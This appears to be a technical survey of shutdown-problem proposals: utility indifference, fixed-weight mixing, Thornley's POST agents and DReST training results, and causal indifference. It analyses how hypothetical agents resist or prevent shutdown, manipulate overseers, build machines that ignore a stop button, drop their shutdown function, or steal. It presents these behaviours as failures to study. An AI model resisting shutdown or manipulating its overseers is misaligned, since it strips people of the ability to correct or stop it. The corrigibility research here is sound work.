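Armstrong's 2010 offset gives the agent no incentive to build the arm. If the agent builds it and the coin lands tails, the arm sends a signal down the wire. The offset compares worlds with the same history up to the chance event, including the coin landing tails. The agent would have received 0 utility if the wire had blocked the signal, so its compensation brings the value of the shutdown to 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and the agent will not build it if doing so lowers its utility even slightly.

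The wire's behaviour is independent of the coin, so learning that the wire blocked the signal does not change the probability of heads. Learning that there was no press does change it, because the agent has made the press depend on the coin. Managing the news therefore comes from conditioning on an event that carries information about how things are going. Computing the bonus under do(no press) would also remove that information.

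Armstrong's protection depends on the agent having no influence over the chance event. Armstrong notes that the agent will behave as if the signal could never get through, and Soares and colleagues object that this will lead it to take bad gambles. For instance, it would risk everything it owns to win a penny if the wire blocks the next signal, even though the designers have made blocking almost impossible.

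### Betting on the button

The 2015 agent makes the same mistake about the press itself. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes an agent that wants paperclips and can bet on whether anyone will press its button. The bet doesn't affect whether anyone does. It creates one paperclip if no one presses the button and destroys a million if someone does. If the probability of a press is one half, the bet loses about half a million paperclips on average. But the agent accepts it because it counts only the cases without a press, where it gains one paperclip.

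The proof shows that this is not just a slip in the choice of f. It concerns two conditions that a designer might want an agent to meet with respect to an event such as a press:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it does not, the agent prefers that action.

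The second condition is meant to capture an agent that won't pay to change the odds of the event. To show that the two conditions conflict, the proof describes a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country the courier visits will probably surrender. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country visited.

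| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to bet against whichever country the courier visits, because that bet is worth 0.8 instead of 0.1 at the same odds. But if the bet is on Southland, having the courier visit Southland instead of Northland saves the 0.1 fee whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer it. Likewise, if the bet is on Northland, the agent must prefer that the courier visit Northland. Together, these preferences form a circle, so for each of the four actions there is another that the agent prefers.

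Every agent without circular preferences must therefore violate one of the conditions in some situation. The 2015 agent satisfies weak indifference but violates sane betting. Whether that is the right condition to violate is debatable, but an agent that will bet a million paperclips to win one is easy to exploit. The proof defines indifference by conditional expectations, so it does not rule out agents that are indifferent in some other sense.

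### Successors without a shutdown function

D4 fails for a different reason. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to write the software controlling all the heavy machinery for a construction project. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but writing the software that way would take a little extra time.

Suppose the project's U_N is 100 with machines that ignore the button and 99.99 with machines that obey it. Suppose also that, after a press, U_S is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000,000 if they don't.

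| Machines | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Value of a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obey the button | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| ignore the button | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 |

The agent builds machines that ignore the button. It expects to be 0.01 better off even if the overseer presses the button, because f compensates for the million. Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent prefers an action that is better under U_N, by however little, to one that is better under U_S, by however much.

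This failure occurs even if the agent learns nothing from a press. Suppose the overseer rolls a die once a day and presses the button on a six, whatever the agent does and however the project is going. A press is then not evidence about anything else, so conditioning and intervening give the same expectations. The numbers in the table do not change, and the agent still chooses the unstoppable machines. The compensation itself causes the problem, because it offsets any loss in U_S. Soares and colleagues therefore regard this problem as harder to fix than managing the news.

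A utility-indifferent agent has no preference between obedient and disobedient machines if both require exactly the same resources, but safety features nearly always require extra. Armstrong acknowledged in his 2015 paper that an indifferent AI might take the button apart if it needed the raw materials, and that designers must therefore combine indifference with more active measures. The 2010 report had expressed the hope that an AI that rewrote itself would keep the modification to its utility function unless it had some special reason not to, such as another agent threatening to blow up AIs that had it. By Theorem 6, a slight saving of time would be reason enough to drop the shutdown function.

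### Indifference to the future

Armstrong extends the method from shutdown to any change of goals. When an agent with utility function u receives a signal to adopt v, its utility becomes

v − E[v | the change happens] + E[u | the signal fails]

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. As before, a chance event gives the signal a tiny probability of failing. The agent maximises u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The formula only works if the utility the agent can produce has an upper limit.

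Such an agent does not prepare for its next goal. If it now wants apples and will soon want oranges, it will cut down an entire orange grove to get one more apple. Armstrong calls this willingness to sacrifice future values "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but concedes it may still be undesirable.

It can also be useful, as an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke shows. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later sells drinks at the bar to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, and the robot judges correctly from their looks two times out of three. It loses a point for asking for identification. A human checks its decision 1% of the time, and it loses a point if the check finds a mistake. It gains a point for each drink sold to someone with a wristband.

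If the robot adds all of this up, an honest policy is worth about 0.50 per guest and giving everyone a wristband is worth 0.99, so it gives everyone a wristband. With a corrective reward between the two jobs, the drinks no longer affect what it does at the door. The robot is then honest, because it loses 1/300 of a point per guest that way and would lose 1/200 by giving everyone a wristband. It stops manipulating the wristbands because, like the construction agent that stops caring about its machines, it can't gain or lose anything through its later goal.

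Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the corrective reward is unstable. An agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it, so the agent has no incentive to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the later goal, which leaves the agent with a small stake in that goal.

A similar stake in U_S would partly solve the problem with the machines. If f refunds 99.9% of the expected U_S and a press has a probability of 0.1, machines that ignore the button now reduce the agent's expected utility by 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100, so it builds obedient ones. But if it could prevent the press by giving up 0.005 utility, it would do better to build the disobedient machines and prevent the press, scoring 99.995 instead of 99.99. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's setting, the agent cannot prevent the change of goals because it comes at a fixed time. With a button, any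 stake in U_S large enough to protect the shutdown function can also give the agent a reason to interfere with the press.

Soares and colleagues trace the difficulty to a tension between D4 and D5. A pure U_N-maximiser would choose the disobedient machines to gain 0.01, so an agent that behaves exactly like one before a press must choose them too. To satisfy D4, the agent has to give up some U_N to preserve its shutdown function, and the desiderata do not specify how much. Requiring it to preserve that function regardless of the loss in U_N would not be safe, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

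## Fixed weights, and agents that ignore the odds of shutdown

Utility indifference makes the pressed and unpressed cases worth the same, so that their odds no longer matter. A designer could instead leave the two values as they are and stop the agent from using the odds. The simplest rule of this kind, which Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls naive utility mixing, gives each case a fixed weight. With weights of three quarters and one quarter, an action a scores

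0.75 · E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[U_S | press; a]

The agent behaves as if the probability of a press were 0.25 whatever it did, so it gains nothing by changing that probability alone.

Unlike a utility-indifferent agent, it also has an incentive to raise U_S. In the construction example, machines that obey the button score about 75, while machines that ignore it score about −250,000 because nothing offsets the million that U_S loses after a press. The agent therefore builds obedient machines. It may even sacrifice too much U_N to do so, since it will give up one unit of U_N for anything more than three units of U_S after a press, even if the real chance of a press is one in a million.

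### The asteroid

Arbital tests the rule on a case where an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Suppose U_N is 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, while U_S is always 0. The agent can leave the button alone, so that whether it is pressed is independent of the asteroid, or it can seize the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits.

| | Leave the button alone | Press only if the asteroid hits |
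|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit, given no press | 0.99 | 0 |
| E[U_N], given no press | 1 | 100 |
| Score | 0.75 | 75 |
| Actual chance of a hit | 0.99 | 0.99 |

After the commitment, the only worlds without a press are the 1% in which the asteroid misses. An ordinary expected utility calculation would multiply their value of 100 by their probability of 0.01 and get 1, the same as before. The fixed weight multiplies that value by 0.75 instead. Because every hit now falls in the pressed case, the agent acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%. It would likewise buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

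The agent's preference for the commitment doesn't depend on U_S placing less weight on asteroids than U_N does. If U_S rated a hit and a miss exactly as U_N does, leaving the button alone would score 1 and the commitment would still score 75.

In the example of the coin and the mechanical arm, with U_S at 0, watching the toss scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 and building the arm scores 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. When U_S is constant, only the term 0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] depends on the action, so this agent ranks its options exactly as a utility-indifferent agent does. It would give up almost 5 units of U_N to have the arm.

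The two designs behave differently when U_S counts harm. The utility-indifferent agent would commit to wrecking a laboratory on tails however badly U_S rated the damage. With fixed weights, if U_S rates the wrecked laboratory at −100, as U_N does, the commitment scores 0.75 × 8.9 − 0.25 × 100, or about −18, so the agent watches the toss instead.

### Weights that match the odds

The weight of 0.25 is arbitrary, and it may be far from the actual chance of a press. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that makes the two agree. The agent looks for a "stable" action a0, meaning one that scores best when the weights are the press probabilities that a0 itself produces. In the version that uses conditioning, a0 must maximise, over all actions a,

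P(no press; a0) · E[U_N | no press; a] + P(press; a0) · E[U_S | press; a]

While comparing actions, the agent treats the weights as fixed, but they have to be accurate for the action it finally takes.

Arbital argues that there may be no such action. Suppose that both utility functions are 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, and that the button has a 0.1 chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. The agent could also commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid hits, or only if it misses.

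| Weight on a press | Action that produces this weight | Score: leave alone | Score: press only on a hit | Score: press only on a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | leave alone | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | press only on a hit | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.01 | press only on a miss | 1 | 99 | 1 |

In every row, some other action scores higher than the one that produced the weights. An agent that started by leaving the button alone would switch to pressing on a hit, then to pressing on a miss, then back again, without end. Choosing between the two commitments by a fair coin toss doesn't help. The chance of a press becomes 0.5, but a press then carries no information about the asteroid, so the toss scores 1 while either commitment scores 50.

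If U_S ignores the asteroid, the stable action is to press the button only if the asteroid hits, so under this rule the agent manages the news. The rule that Olah and Taylor actually proposed intervenes on the button instead of conditioning on it, which removes this incentive but creates another problem.

### What fixed weights have to give up

Any rule with fixed weights satisfies the weak indifference condition from *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, because an action with a higher expected utility both with and without the event always gets the higher score. By the theorem, an agent that follows such a rule must sometimes violate the other condition, sane pure bets, or have circular preferences. In the story of the two countries at war, an agent that gives each country's victory a weight of one half assigns a score of 0.5 to betting on the country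 its courier visits and 0.4 to betting against it. It therefore takes a bet worth 0.1 over one worth 0.8 at the same odds.

A milder condition still leads to weak indifference. It says only that the agent is indifferent between two actions if they have the same expected utility given the event and the same expected utility given its absence. Suppose A is better than B in both cases, and imagine an action C with A's expected utility in each case but B's odds of the event. An agent that bets sensibly prefers C to B, and the milder condition makes it indifferent between A and C. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer A to B, as weak indifference requires.

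The theorem holds for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes. Weak indifference formalises D2 and D3, and sane pure bets formalises part of D5.

A commenter on the proof questions whether corrigible agents should bet sanely at all. Suppose an AI could raise human intelligence through careful trials, or faster with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If both plans leave the chance of a button press near zero, the sane pure bets condition favours the virus, because it compares only the odds of a press and not how the agent brought them about. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't make bad bets about an ordinary war any less harmful.

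### Three theorems about preferences

The theorems in Thornley's 2024 paper, *The shutdown problem*, cover a wider class of agents, including many that don't maximise an expected utility. The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the probability of a press. If it prefers what follows when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what follows a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem assumes that:

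- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- it thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next;
- it doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button;
- it doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

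The last condition matters most, because an agent can make the outcome without a press more likely by preventing the press.

The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. It keeps transitivity and the condition about what else is available, and adds completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Any improvement to one option breaks exact indifference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It might discover between zero and five facts before an early shutdown, or between zero and five before a late one, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs.

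In practice, interfering with a button takes time and energy, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem shows that this deterrent weakens as the agent becomes more patient. It uses the Second Theorem's conditions and assumes that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and the time of shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and sees no value in an extra step with no discoveries. It will then forgo the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101, and a more patient agent will forgo more.

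Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog, for example, prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. If the overseer can make a request before the agent decides what to do about the button, the request is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. An agent that respects human preferences will also care whether it has defied the request, which violates the third condition in the list. The objection is a fair criticism of what the theorem can prove about future systems, but it relies on the agent already caring about the right things.

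Thornley considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but expects two difficulties. The dislike might cover only the methods that came up in training, leaving out decoy buttons or misleading arguments. It might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity to manipulate the button. As for the other conditions, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead, or didn't want better chances of getting what it prefers, would be of little use. The more impatient an agent is, the less useful it becomes. Armstrong's correction term violates the condition about what else is available, and Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness.

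### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown, and its length depends on when shutdown comes. The agent can prefer two paperclips to one if both runs last equally long, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths. This lack of preference differs from exact indifference because it remains when one of the runs is improved. Similarly, someone torn between two very different careers may be just as torn after one employer offers slightly more money.

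Thornley takes lacking a preference to mean sometimes choosing one option and sometimes the other, but argues that a POST-agent need not resist shutdown at random. On this argument, a competent agent never considers any length strictly impossible, so resisting and allowing shutdown are both gambles over the same set of lengths, and the agent can have preferences between such gambles.

Under the next principle, which Thornley calls **neutrality**, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Similarly, if an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel if you have no preference between the flavours. Stated exactly, the agent chooses option X over Y if X is better given at least one length and at least as good given every other.

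Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in each case (1 rather than 0, and 3 rather than 2). The argument works whenever resisting uses resources the agent could have put towards its goal, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. As an exception, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

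Neutrality often gives no verdict. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or $3 later, and the later payment arrives only if the agent is still running. Taking the dollar is better given an early shutdown, and investing is better given a late one. Thornley therefore adds conditions that make the agent's utilities for different lengths comparable, and derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+:

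score of X = Σ_l u_l(X given length l)

Here u_l is the agent's utility function for runs of length l. The agent adds up its expected utility given each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

This is also fixed mixing, but over run lengths instead of the pressed and unpressed cases. The weights needn't be equal. If designers want the agent to act as though one length were half as likely as another, they can train it to count each dollar half as much in runs of that length. Thornley considers this an advantage over Armstrong's agents, which act as if shutdown were impossible and so make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly shut down before the investments pay off.

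### Conditioning on the time of shutdown

Thornley's agent conditions on the time of shutdown. To evaluate an option given a late shutdown, it considers the worlds in which it takes that option and shutdown comes late, so the timing counts as evidence about everything else. Thornley notes that this happens even if the agent follows causal decision theory, because the agent only needs to condition on the time of shutdown, not on its own choice.

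Suppose that in the coin toss, heads is worth 10 and tails 0, whether or not the agent is still running. If the agent watches, the chance of an early shutdown is 0.1 either way. If it builds the arm, the chance is 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails. Building the arm then has an expected value of 1 given an early shutdown and 9 given a late one, while watching has an expected value of 5 in both cases.

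| Weight on early shutdown | Score for watching | Score for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 8.92 |

A weight of 0.5 on early shutdown happens to equal the real chance of early shutdown with the arm in place, so the score is the true average and the agent gains nothing by building the arm. With any lower weight, the agent builds it. Thornley wants the agent to treat early shutdown as unlikely so that it will be useful, but that requires the low weights that make the arm look best.

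Thornley accepts that neutral agents manage the news, and gives a case in which the agent resists shutdown if it gets good news. A money-making agent has secured $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, it will earn nothing more before a late shutdown. If the toss goes well, it could earn another $3, but the overseers will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the toss goes well, which raises the chance of earning the $3 from 0.1 to 0.4. If shutdown is early, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown is late, it expects $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it costs nothing.

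Thornley nevertheless expects little trouble in practice. Once the agent has seen the toss, it won't spend resources on resisting, so the danger is limited to commitments it can make beforehand. Those take resources too, and a robot that costs $1 isn't worth building. By the same figures, an agent with equal weights would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot, and one that puts nearly all its weight on late shutdown would pay up to about 83 cents. In this example, making the agent more useful and making it safer therefore require shifting the weights in opposite directions.

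A neutral agent also chooses the cheapest method, even if that method is obvious. If it can buy a hidden robot for $1 or a conspicuous one for 50 cents, it picks the conspicuous one, although the overseers will then almost certainly shut it down at once. Thornley adds that if a cheap method is hidden, the agent will probably commit to shutting itself down unless it gets the very best news, which he considers fairly benign. This behaviour is benign as far as control is concerned, but it is also the gambling that Soares and colleagues warned about.

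Conditioning on length can also favour open resistance. Suppose that if the paperclip agent resisted and survived, it would take this as a sign of its own power and expect 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3. Neutrality no longer requires the agent to allow shutdown, and under Neutrality+ with equal weights it must resist. Thornley replies that the agent would make only a token effort, because surviving after that would be an even stronger sign of power. In his example, that effort raises its chance of a late shutdown from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects such effects to fade as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities.

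### When an unlikely outcome decides the choice

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* objects more generally that an agent like Thornley's can base its choices mostly on what it expects in very unlikely events, which may make it perform badly or behave incorrigibly. The agent that reads survival as a sign of power is an example of the second problem.

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown can also easily perform poorly. Suppose a steady plan is worth 5 whether or not shutdown comes early. A reckless plan has a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding early shutdown, and is worth 100 if it does and nothing otherwise. If both cases get a weight of 1, the steady plan scores 10 and the reckless plan 100, although their expected values are 5 and 0.0001.

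Thornley's adjustable weights are a partial answer. If late shutdown has a weight of 1%, the steady plan scores 5 and the reckless one scores 1. But an agent with that weight would also neglect ordinary long-term work. The designers must fix the weights in training, whereas the chance of surviving depends on what the agent does.

In one of Thornley's examples, no choice of weights helps. An agent can work, which earns its user $1 now and a 99% chance of another $100 later, or steal, which earns $2 now and a 1% chance of another $100 later. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns $2 instead of $1 if shutdown comes early, and $102 instead of $101 if it comes late, so every neutral agent steals.

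Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you end up in jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. That argument ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail. Thornley, discussing a similar case about paying someone to protect a parked car, replies that such reasoning goes wrong only for people who prefer one of the two outcomes, say an intact windscreen to a smashed one. A POST-agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake given its preferences, although its user is still about $97 worse off.

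Thornley's practical answer is that the thief doesn't resist shutdown, so its designers can switch it off, retrain it to dislike illegal acts and try again. If retraining lowers the immediate value of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent works instead of stealing. Neither this answer nor Goldstein and Robinson's similar one covers irreversible harm, which an agent that ignores the odds of being stopped will risk for a small gain.

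Neutral agents can still be careful about dangers other than shutdown. Thornley defines a run's length by when the shutdown signal arrives, so being hit by a car doesn't shorten the run. A litter-collecting robot that expects the signal at step 5 will wait for a gap in traffic, because waiting is worth 3 to it and crossing at once, with an even chance of destruction, is worth 2.

### Training agents to be neutral

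Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that always picks the run length with the highest reward. Thornley's method trains the agent to vary its choice by lowering the reward each time it repeats a length and hiding its earlier choices from it.

Suppose that an agent can choose between two run lengths, that each run earns 1 before any discount, and that the reward halves for every earlier run of the same length. Four long runs earn 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 1.9. Alternating lengths over four runs would earn 3, but the agent can't remember which length it chose last. Choosing at random each time earns about 2.7 on average, so the agent learns to randomise. Within each run, it still earns most by doing the task well. Thornley and his collaborators call this reward scheme DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories).

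Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used it to train both game-playing agents and language models. The game-playing agents move around a grid collecting coins and can step on buttons that delay shutdown. The experimenters score them on two measures:

- **Neutrality** is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l). With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for an agent that always picks the same length.
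- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, comparing each run with the best possible run of the same length.

On grids they had not seen in training, DReST agents scored 11% higher on usefulness than baseline agents when trained with PPO and 18% higher when trained with A2C (both standard learning algorithms).

Thorstad points out that this measure of usefulness leaves out the main drawback of neutrality. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers nine. An agent that splits its runs evenly between the two and collects every coin within reach gets the maximum score on both measures and averages five coins per run. An agent that always extends its run gets nine. Adding coins to the long run can make this gap arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

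The language models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by current standards. After fine-tuning them, Cullen and colleagues gave them a kind of choice absent from training, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurs.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
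| Share of prompts on which paying is the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row tests the theory better than the second, which looks like a near-complete success. A neutral agent should have zero probability of giving something up to influence shutdown. A model that did so 30% of the time on every prompt, and always had some likelier alternative, would produce Qwen's 0.30 in the first row and a share of zero in the second. These results are therefore compatible with a model that has learned to vary its choices, which DReST rewards directly, but has only partly learned not to give things up to influence shutdown.

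## Intervening on the button or on the wish to press it

A designer can keep the fixed weights and change how the agent supposes each case. The agent then intervenes on the press instead of conditioning on it, and scores an action a by

q · E[U_N | do(no press); a] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(press); a]

where q is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Carey and Everitt call this design causal indifference and credit it to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. Their own version adds the two expectations without weights, so the scale of U_S decides how much a press matters.

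### What the arm is worth now

In the coin toss, the arm presses the button if the coin lands tails. The intervention do(no press) cuts every arrow into the button, including the one from the arm. The button therefore stays unpressed whatever the arm does, and the coin still lands heads half the time, so expected U_N is 5 with or without the arm. With U_S at 0 and q at 0.75, both options score 3.75, whereas the arm scored 7.5 under conditioning. If building the arm lowers the score even slightly, the agent won't build it.

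The agent also gains nothing from the related tricks. Suppose it considers wrecking a laboratory on tails so that its overseer will press the button. Under do(no press), the calculation still counts the wreckage, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. The agent also has no reason to remove a mechanism that presses the button on heads, because the toss is worth 5 with or without it. A utility-indifferent agent would give up almost 5 to remove the mechanism.

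The causally indifferent agent also prepares for shutdown. In the construction example with q at 0.75, machines that obey the button score about 75, while machines that ignore it score about −249,925. The agent prepares because U_S has a fixed weight, which was also true of the agent that combined fixed weights with conditioning. Unlike that agent, the causally indifferent agent has no reason to manage the news.

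*Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a post that independently reinvented the design, gives a more everyday example. An agent has to fill a cauldron, but a circuit breaker is broken, and the stop button won't work until somebody fixes it. An agent that supposes only that nobody presses the button regards the repair as a waste of time. Suppose instead that the agent gives a weight of one half to the button being up and one half to it being down. Filling the cauldron scores 10 if the button is up, stopping scores 10 if it is down, and the repair lowers the score by 0.1 if the button is up. Without the repair, the agent can't tell the two cases apart and scores 5 whatever it does. With the repair, it scores 0.5 × 9.9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.95.

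The same agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches itself off when the button is pressed. But an accidental press changes nothing in its calculation, so if someone leaves the button on the floor, the agent won't bother to step around it.

Until the agent knows whether the button has been pressed, it tries to keep both goals achievable. Suppose using its material in a factory would score 100 under U_N and 0 under U_S, while using it for an orderly dismantling would score 0 under U_N and 100 under U_S. Waiting until the button's state is clear lowers the score by 5. With equal weights on the two goals, committing early to either use scores 50 and waiting scores 95. Taylor expected such an agent to put off important decisions and gather resources in the meantime. Overseers may not want an agent to stockpile resources just before they decide whether to stop it.

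### A die that jams the button

Taylor also described a physical arrangement that gives an ordinary expected-utility maximiser the same incentives. It works like this:

1. Before the one moment at which anybody can press the button, a hidden three-sided die lands on a, b or blank. The sides a and b each have a tiny probability ε, say one in a million.
2. On a, an invisible mechanism jams the button so that it stays up. On b, an invisible mechanism pushes it down. On blank, the button goes down if and only if something pushes it.
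3. The agent sees the button but never the die.
4. Its utility is q · U_N if the die landed on a, (1 − q) · U_S if it landed on b, and zero if it landed on blank.

The die is independent of everything else, and it alone determines the button's position in the worlds that count towards the agent's utility. The agent's expected utility is therefore ε times the score for causal indifference, so the same choices maximise both.

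Once the agent looks at the button, it needs no further instructions. If the button is down, the die cannot have landed on a, so the agent can gain only in worlds where it landed on b, and it maximises U_S. If the button is up, it maximises U_N by the same reasoning. Because the agent keeps one utility function throughout, its goals don't conflict with those of its later self, as they can when a correction term changes.

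Setting q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference, much like Armstrong's wire with its tiny chance of blocking the signal. Whatever the value of q, the agent ignores 999,998 of every million worlds, including nearly all those in which the usual causes lead to a button press. Taylor traced two failures to the agent ignoring these worlds.

### Bets that assume a broken button

This agent cares only about worlds in which trying to press the button has no effect on whether it is pressed, so it will accept bets that make sense only in those worlds.

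Suppose the overseer pushes the button in 10% of runs, and the button stays up after about one push in a million. A bookmaker offers the agent a bet in which it wins 20 paperclips if the overseer pushes and the button stays up, and loses one paperclip otherwise. Under do(no press), the overseer still pushes in 10% of runs but the button always stays up, so the agent values the bet at 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 paperclips. In reality, the agent loses a paperclip in practically every run. If U_S is indifferent to paperclips, taking the bet doesn't lower the do(press) half of the score.

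The impossibility theorem about sane bets doesn't directly cover this agent, but the agent still bets badly. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* was later marked obsolete by its author for this reason.

Losing a few paperclips for the sake of corrigibility may be tolerable, but the agent uses the same assumption in its ordinary work. If an overseer announces that the button will be pressed at noon, the agent should finish anything delicate by then. A causally indifferent agent learns nothing about the button from the announcement, so it plans its morning as if none had been made.

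### Overseers who don't give up

Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out the more serious failure to Taylor. If people push a shutdown button and it jams, they will probably try something else, such as bombs in Taylor's example. The agent cares about U_N only in worlds where the button stays up. In some of those worlds, people have tried to press it, failed and started bombing. The agent would like to prevent the bombing, for instance by manipulating people into accepting that the button didn't work.

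Suppose again that the overseer pushes the button in 10% of runs, that U_N is 10 if the agent is left alone and 0 if it is bombed, and that the manipulation always works but reduces utility by 0.5.

| How the agent supposes "no press" | Leave people alone | Manipulate them |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 10 | 9.5 |
| Intervening | 9 | 9.5 |

Conditioning on no press gives the right answer here. If the button works and was not pressed, nobody tried to press it, so the agent has no one to pacify. Intervening to prevent the press keeps the 10% who tried and supposes that the button jams, so the agent accepts a loss to manipulate them. It does this in advance, in ordinary runs, even though the button works. People manipulated into not fighting a jammed button may also be slower to press a working one, so the manipulation could weaken the signal that the design was supposed to leave alone.

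Overseers could promise not to resist if the button fails. Taylor considered this brittle and unrealistic, and it would also mean giving up the backup in the one case where they need it. Taylor suspected that a better design would avoid causal counterfactuals altogether, but wasn't sure one existed.

### Letting the weights follow the odds

Both failures also affect the rule that Chris Olah devised and Taylor helped to formalise in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The rule is the causal version of the search for a stable action, in which the weights match the odds. With intervention, a stable choice always exists if the agent may randomise.

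The choice can be strange. In Taylor's example, the agent has four possible actions. Its utility is the number of paperclips if the button stays up, and depends on how promptly it shuts down if the button is pressed.

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility, button up | Utility, button down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | stays up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | goes down | 0 | 5 |
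| Make 10 paperclips | overseer presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | stays up | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, the button stays up, in which case it should have made ten paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, the overseer presses the button, in which case it should have shut down. The stable choice is to pick between these two actions by tossing a fair coin. Each then scores 5, more than destroying the button (4.5) or pressing it (2.5).

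The agent leaves the button alone, but it shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when somebody does. Its real utility is 0 however the coin lands, although it scores itself at 5. In a ten-step version of the game, the overseer presses the button after the eighth paperclip. Under one of the optimal policies, the agent makes seven paperclips half the time and ten the other half, continuing after the press. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this and found none that was stable. A fixed q at least avoids making the agent's weights depend on its own behaviour.

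### Two subagents with a veto each

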